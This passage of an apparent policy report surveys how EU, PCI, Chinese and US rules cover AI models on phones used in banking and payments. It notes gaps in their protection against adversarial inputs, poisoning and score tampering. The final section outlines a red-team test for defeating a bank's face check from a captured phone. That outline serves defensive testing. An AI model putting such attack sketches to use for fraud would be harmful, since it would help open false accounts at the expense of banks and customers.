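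| Chinese central bank rules | Some binding, some recommended | Financial data, apps and algorithms |
| US guidance on model risk | Not enforceable | Models used by banks, mainly large ones |

DORA requires financial institutions to manage their IT risks, report major incidents and have documented policies for updates. They must test the systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. Larger or more important institutions that the authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally every three years. In these tests, specialists imitate real attacks on live systems.

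Such a test could include an attempt to pass a bank's face check from an altered phone, but DORA does not specifically require this, and a team could spend its time on the payment network instead. The customer's phone is also not the bank's equipment, although the bank should protect the app and the server that accepts the app's results.

### What the AI Act covers, and when

The AI Act sets additional duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The list in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, moved the date to 2 December 2027.

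A credit-scoring system already in use on that date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore introduce a model in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it left the design largely unchanged. Frequent updates to a model on phones make this harder to judge, because the lender has to decide when small changes add up to a significant one.

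Some financial uses that are more likely to involve phones fall outside the list. The annex, as reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes biometric verification meant only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that systems intended mainly for fraud detection are not high-risk either. The same normally applies to anti-money-laundering systems, unless the institution also intends to use them for credit scoring. The special duties therefore apply to the lending model, which a bank can easily keep on its server, but generally not to the face check on the customer's phone.

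The European Commission's *Article 15* sets duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for covered systems. These include measures, where appropriate, against poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality, a list unusually close to the attacks that researchers study. But the article requires an "appropriate" level of protection and does not specify how many queries, captured phones or false participants a system should withstand.

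The EU AI Act also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. The likely attacker of a lending model on an applicant's phone is the applicant, who may not count as an unauthorised third party. Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the relevant provisions and discuss the benchmarks and measurement methods needed to apply them.

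Technical standards should eventually supply some of this detail. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their release, which leaves providers three months to use it before the duties apply.

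### Payment terminals and merchants' phones

The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the major card networks, sets security standards for card payments. Its standard for terminals comes closest to stating the resources an attacker is assumed to have. Laboratories attack a terminal and score each attack by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it requires. The terminal passes if successful attacks would score above a set threshold.

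This method could also work for AI models, but the terminal standard uses it to protect PINs, card data and the keys that encrypt them. A high score shows that one terminal is difficult to open, but it does not measure how often an adversarial input designed on that terminal's model would work on the others.

Small merchants can also accept cards on an ordinary phone. PCI SSC's standard for this, described in *PCI Mobile Payments on COTS (MPoC) Standard Version 1.1 Now Available*, covers contactless payments and PIN entry on phones and other off-the-shelf devices. According to the test laboratory Intertek (2023), the standard treats these devices as untrusted and compensates with several layers of security, including software protection, attestation and monitoring. PCI SSC's *Mobile Payments Update* (2022) lists attestation and monitoring as a product that PCI SSC approves separately from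 the payment software, so a small payment company does not have to build its own.

MPoC is replacing two older standards, one for PIN entry and one for contactless payments. According to PCI SSC's *PCI SPoC and PCI CPoC Sunset Bulletin* (2026), their wind-down period ran from 1 May to 31 October 2026. The council still accepted new products under the old standards during that time.

A bank could use a similar approach for its customers' phones, because MPoC assumes that an attacker may control the phone. However, a merchant's phone handles other people's cards, and the payment company can cut off a merchant who refuses monitoring. A bank has to serve customers with old phones, and some customers will object to an app that monitors the device closely. MPoC also protects card data and PINs, which the bank can verify by other means, whereas a liveness score may be the only evidence the bank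 receives.

### Chinese standards and US guidance

China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, has separate standards for financial apps and AI algorithms. A 2019 standard covers the security of mobile financial apps, and the bank instructed institutions to strengthen their apps accordingly. A recommended standard from 2021 describes how to evaluate AI algorithms in finance for security, explainability, accuracy and performance. Binding rules on data security in the central bank's areas of responsibility took effect in June 2025.

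An institution may evaluate an algorithm under one standard and the app that contains it under another, which can miss weaknesses in how the two interact. Even if a liveness model does well in its evaluation and the app passes its own, a fraudster with an altered phone may be able to replace the model's score after the model produces it. The institution can check for this failure by testing whether the server accepts a false score.

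Three US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, so it would cover a conventional fraud model but not a bank's chat assistant.

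Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what the regulators withdrew, including the 2011 guidance that banks had long relied on and a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance recommends checking a model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it as conditions change. It applies the same principles to models from outside suppliers, even when a bank cannot see the code. A bank that buys a liveness model could compare the customers who passed with later reports of stolen identities. A sudden rise in fraud among those customers might reveal an attack, but only after some of the accounts had been used.

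These methods check whether a model still works as expected. The guidance's sections on validation and monitoring do not describe attempts to steal a model, tamper with the phone it runs on or deceive it.

None of these rules specifies a test of whether an attack developed on one captured phone also works on others. To test a face check this way, a team would receive one phone, a fixed budget and a copy of the bank's public app. The team would try to open a false account, then repeat the attack from phones it had not prepared, while the bank tried to detect it and block further attempts. The test would measure how much the first false account cost, how many more the team opened and how long the bank took to stop them. An institution subject to DORA's penetration tests could ask to include this test in its next one.
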